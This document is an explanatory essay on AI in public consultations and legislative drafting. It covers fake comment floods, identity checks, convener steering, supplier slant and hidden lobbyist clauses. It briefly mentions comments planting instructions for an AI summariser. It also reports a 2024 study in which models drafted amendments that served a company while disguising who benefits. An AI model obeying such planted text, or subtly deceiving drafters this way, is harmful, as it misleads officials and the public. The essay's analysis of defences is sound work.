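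Government Technology reprinted a Los Angeles Times story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the story is less certain than that title and says nobody knows how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI for these emails. Agency staff contacted 172 of the named senders and got five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who hadn't agreed to the letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

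The emails had other warning signs. Several under different names came from one CiviClick address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency itself had written. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

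A British consultation shows how much fake responses can distort a total. In 2023 the health department received 118,756 responses on smoking and youth vaping and classified 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent, according to University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). With every response included, 81.3% of people appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the suspected fakes, 79.6% supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The department excluded the suspected fakes, and the ban went ahead.

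These fakes were crude. Nearly all answered only the same three multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can do without AI. Nobody has identified the sender. Fakes that answered every question and included a few original sentences would have been much harder to catch.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the public comment counts on Regulations.gov, the US federal comment website, without sending many comments. The form let a sender state how many people a comment represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

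The cheapest safeguard is to give the number of comments no weight, which US rulemaking law allows, as Marcum and Paine point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). But elected politicians will always want to know how many voters are angry. They could commission a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Campaigners can't flood a poll, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. However, a poll costs money, and many respondents will not have thought about the subject before.

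Ignoring comment totals does not prevent every attack, because a sender can also plant instructions for the model that summarises the comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this weakness and possible defences.

### Identity checks, anonymity and access

Schmitz suggested to Stokel-Walker that governments could stop floods of comments by limiting each citizen to one. To enforce that limit, a convener has to know who is writing. An identity check would probably have stopped the fake comments on vaping and exposed anyone who used other people's names in California. It would not stop a company from persuading 20,000 real people to send letters it had written, which is ordinary campaigning.

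Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees, logins and similar obstacles mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. Ireland's office for appeals about access to environmental information faced this problem in 2026, when it stopped accepting appeals by email and required people to use a web form or the post. Staff had complained of AI-written appeals so long that they risked missing the argument, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). But one official admitted that the office hadn't yet seen many such appeals, another worried about accessibility, and a third noted that people could still paste AI text into the form.

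The form's word limit is probably more useful than the ban on email because it keeps submissions readable, whoever wrote them. But a consultation would need to let engineers and other specialists attach longer evidence.

Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee of a large landlord might want to report that the company paints over damp instead of repairing it. The convener can accommodate this by counting only comments from verified people towards any total. Officials would still have to consider the arguments in all comments, because a false name doesn't make an argument wrong. A separate body could verify people and tell the ministry only that each one is a real resident who has commented once. This protects privacy better than giving the ministry the names, but somebody has to pay for the system and keep it secure.

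These checks should establish whether a real person agreed to send the comment, not whether AI wrote it. A tenant who finds writing difficult may need help from AI.

### What the convener controls

Filtering out fake responses lets the convener decide which responses count. The British health department did not disclose its detection methods and refused to give the researchers the data they needed to verify its classification. The department was very likely right, given how uniform the answers were, but a less honest convener could label inconvenient responses as bots, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Government Executive reported a similar worry from Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, that officials could tell an AI model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. There are no known cases of officials doing this. An outside auditor could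 check a random sample of the removed responses in confidence, though this would cause some delay and require sharing personal data with one more body.

A convener can also steer the result before anyone comments. If a ministry asks how landlords and tenants should share responsibility for damp, it has already assumed that tenants are partly at fault, and an assembly is less likely to propose a strict duty on landlords. The choice of experts and briefing material can also steer the result. In 2007 the British government consulted the public about new nuclear power stations, partly through day-long meetings. Greenpeace complained about the material, and in 2008, after the government had approved the power stations, the Market Research Society's standards board found that some of it was misleading or unbalanced enough to risk leading people towards a particular answer.

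AI adds two less visible choices: the rule for selecting points and the instructions for the drafting model. A different rule could have selected different statements from Taiwan's Uber survey. An instruction such as "keep costs low for landlords" could slightly weaken every duty in a bill, and a reader of the finished clauses could not tell why. The public's involvement would then legitimize the convener's choices, much like the veil that Hudson describes.

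Outsiders should be suspicious if the convener changes the question late, invites experts mostly from one side, or announces the selection rule after the voting. A steering group with members from opposing sides can prevent much of this by approving these choices and the model's instructions before the process starts. The group may take weeks to agree, and a member who wants no rule can use it to stall, so it needs a deadline, after which an independent chair decides.

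### Dependence on one supplier's model

An AI supplier can influence a draft without meaning to, especially if the ministry can't easily switch suppliers. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to a model and a supplier's bargaining power could affect decisions.

McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that in 2025 Virginia's governor ordered every state agency to use a tool from one company, Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut regulation by a third. Vulcan's chief executive has disputed what the article says about two other clients. If agencies judge such a tool by how much it finds to cut, the supplier has a reason to make it find a lot, even if nobody at the company cares about any particular rule.

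In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suddenly began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, which it then published. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so strange, but hardly anyone would notice if a model became slightly more likely to write "may" instead of "must". A ministry can watch for this by giving the model the same 50 drafting tasks every month and counting the duties, powers and exceptions in the results. Running the tasks is cheap, but a lawyer has to read the drafts that change.

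There is also evidence of political slant. Bot Mutiny mentions a study in which Grok picked the Republican in 92% of forced choices between candidates in the US midterm elections, while an OpenAI model picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect how ChatGPT behaves. Choosing a candidate is also very different from wording a duty to repair damp. Still, a slanted assistant can influence the person using it. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media, some with help from a model set to favour one side. Those who had this help moved towards the model's side, both in their writing and in the opinions they gave afterwards.

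Nobody appears to have shown that a supplier's slant, intended or not, changed a clause that a legislature adopted. The evidence for the separate steps is strong enough to justify testing for such an effect, but not to justify assuming that laws drafted with AI are already biased.

The conflict of interest is most obvious when the rule concerns AI itself. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 US elections. Legislators may use the same companies' models to draft the laws that govern those companies. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley told McQue that this is a serious concern. But when she asked a model about the risks of AI, it gave her evidence that the technology is risky, which she had not expected.

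Drafters can test for this kind of bias by having the model write a liability rule for AI developers and then the same rule for drug companies. If the AI version has more exceptions, somebody should ask why, although the two industries differ enough that there could be a good reason. Switching to another AI company's model solves little, because nearly every company that makes a capable model has a stake in AI law. Lawyers should therefore write the main duties and exemptions themselves in the few bills that regulate AI. This will take longer, but they can still use models to look for mistakes.

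### Small clauses in long bills

An interested party may do best by adding a small provision and leaving the agreed points alone. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2023) argue that AI will make it much cheaper to produce "microlegislation", small provisions that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that few readers notice. The political scientist Amy McKay, who coined the term, studied 564 amendments that a US Senate committee considered for Obamacare, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and contributions to senators on the committee raised an amendment's chances of passing.

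Sanders and Schneier imagine a lobbying system with three parts. A language model writes a very large number of small changes to a bill and predicts whether a reader would notice what each one does. An economic model estimates which changes would earn the client the most money. A third model, trained on past votes and contributions, identifies which legislators to approach. People would still have to supply access and money, so the system would mainly help those who already have both. Sanders and Schneier expect it to matter most in states and towns, because lobbyists now tend to concentrate on Congress or a single state.

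The first part has the best evidence. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) reports experiments in which models wrote amendments that served a company while disguising who would benefit. The complete system was hypothetical when Sanders and Schneier described it. Policy staff in Vermont worry that lobbyists will use AI to write amendments that reach a committee without legal review, but Priestley knows of no example. The lack of known examples is only weak reassurance, since a well-hidden clause would go unnoticed.

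AI can also help outsiders find such clauses. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, accept that the same tools can find loopholes or create them. Ilves's website already checks every Estonian bill for mistakes. Suppose a bill has 200 clauses and a lobbyist planted two of them. A tool that catches 90% of planted clauses and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 12, probably including both planted ones. A journalist who would never read the whole bill could read those 12 clauses in an hour.

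However, the lobbyist can run the same tool first and reword the clause until the warning disappears. The lobbyist can also keep trying. Planting one clause in each of ten bills gives about a 65% chance that at least one gets through, even if reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each.

Time to check a draft probably matters more than the quality of the tools. Outsiders with a week can check a suspicious clause against company accounts and ask experts about it, but they can do very little if the clause appears the night before the vote. Sanders and Schneier recommend shorter bills on single subjects, more time between amendments and votes, and prompt disclosure of what lobbyists asked for. A fixed pause of several days would be the simplest of these to enforce. But it would slow urgent laws and give opponents time to break up a fragile compromise, which is one reason leaders like to vote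 quickly.

### An exemption that empties the rule

Suppose that the housing bill contains all 40 points the assembly agreed, including the duty on large landlords to repair damp within 14 days. Late in the drafting, someone adds a sentence to the definitions:

> "Large landlord" does not include a landlord who uses a managing agent.

Every agreed point is still in the bill, so coverage is 100%. The sentence sits in a definition that the bill needed anyway, so grounding may not change either, and the repair clause is unchanged. But if large landlords own 200,000 homes and use agents for 180,000 of them, only the tenants in the other 20,000 homes keep the protection. That number could soon fall, because a landlord can escape the duty by hiring an agent.

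One plausible reason for the exemption is that agents are professionals and may already handle repairs well. If that was the reason, the drafter should have stated it and given some evidence. A late, unattributed change to a definition is a warning sign, especially if it matches the business model of an identifiable group of companies.

Reviewers are more likely to catch such a clause if they test the bill on concrete cases as well as comparing its wording with the agreed points. They could describe 20 tenants with different landlords, buildings and contracts, and work out what each could demand under the whole bill. They should also ask how a landlord would avoid the duty. Language models suit both tasks because they can go through thousands of combinations, but a lawyer needs to confirm the important answers. The ministry needs to know how many homes fall into each group, and it may have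 to pay for a survey to find out.

### Lobbyists as the baseline

A defender of AI drafting can fairly object that lobbyists already write a lot of law. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on financial derivatives. USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found in 2019 that, over eight years, US state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from interest groups' model texts, and that more than 2,100 of those bills had become law. Sanders and Schneier cite research that found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text.

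Many state legislators, including those in Vermont, have no paid staff, so AI drafting should often be compared with a lobbyist's free draft rather than a neutral expert's work. AI could reduce capture for these legislators, because one who asks a general chatbot for a first draft and then has a lawyer correct it may well end up with a more balanced bill than one who accepts a trade association's text.

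AI is worse than lobbying in two ways, though. First, a legislator usually knows whom a lobbyist works for and can hear from the other side, but can't look up a model's slant in a register. Second, lobbyists want different things, while a single popular model could skew drafts in many legislatures the same way at once. A small bias that would hardly matter in one state could matter a good deal across 50. Lobbyists will also use AI, so legislators may face more requests for favourable clauses even if their own tools are neutral.

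### Choosing between the safeguards

The main safeguards work against different parties, and each has a weakness that a determined interest could use.

| Safeguard | Works best against | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | One supplier's slant or a sudden change | Habits the models share, or a biased instruction given to all of them | Staff time to settle differences |
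| Separate drafting and checking bodies | A drafter who favours one side | Pressure from a minister who controls both | A second team and some delay |
| Open tools | Dependence on a supplier and unannounced changes | Slant from the training data | Computers and engineers, and perhaps a weaker model |
| Published instructions | A convener who steers the model | Requests made in private meetings | Lobbyists can study them too |
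| Conflict-of-interest rules | Experts, contractors and suppliers with a stake | Interests that nobody declares | Fewer qualified people to choose from |
| Participants' power to reject | Departures from what they agreed | Clauses whose effect they can't see | Delay, and lobbying of the participants |

Adding more AI models is the easiest safeguard to buy, but independent people matter more. If one official gives the same slanted instruction to three models, the ministry will probably get three slanted drafts. A checking body that reports to parliament can question the instruction as well as the drafts. Small councils that can't afford a second team could check each other's drafts, since a neighbouring council's lawyer has less reason to please a local developer.

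Open Rights Group argues that cheaper open-source tools would give the British public better value than contracts with large technology companies. For drafting, the main advantage is that a ministry can download an open model, run it on its own computers and keep the same version for as long as it likes, which protects the ministry from sudden changes. An open model can still be politically biased, and nobody can find that bias just by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model, so the ministry still has to test what the model writes.

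Conflict-of-interest rules should cover organised comment campaigns as well as experts and suppliers. If California had required campaigns to name their funders, the board would have known who wanted the heater rules to fail, whether or not any of the emails were fake. This requirement should apply only to campaigns above a certain size, perhaps 500 comments, so that it doesn't burden a residents' group that sends a shared letter.

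Participants can use their power to reject a draft only if they understand what it does. Few assembly members would notice the exemption for managing agents in a list of definitions, but most would object if they learned that it left only 20,000 of the 200,000 homes covered. The checking body should therefore give participants the results of its test cases along with the text.

However, giving participants a final veto would be risky. Landlords who want no new duties would only have to persuade about half of the hundred members to reject the bill, and they could present the rejection as a defence of the assembly's wishes. It would be safer to let participants send the draft back once, with published reasons, and require the minister to answer them before parliament votes.
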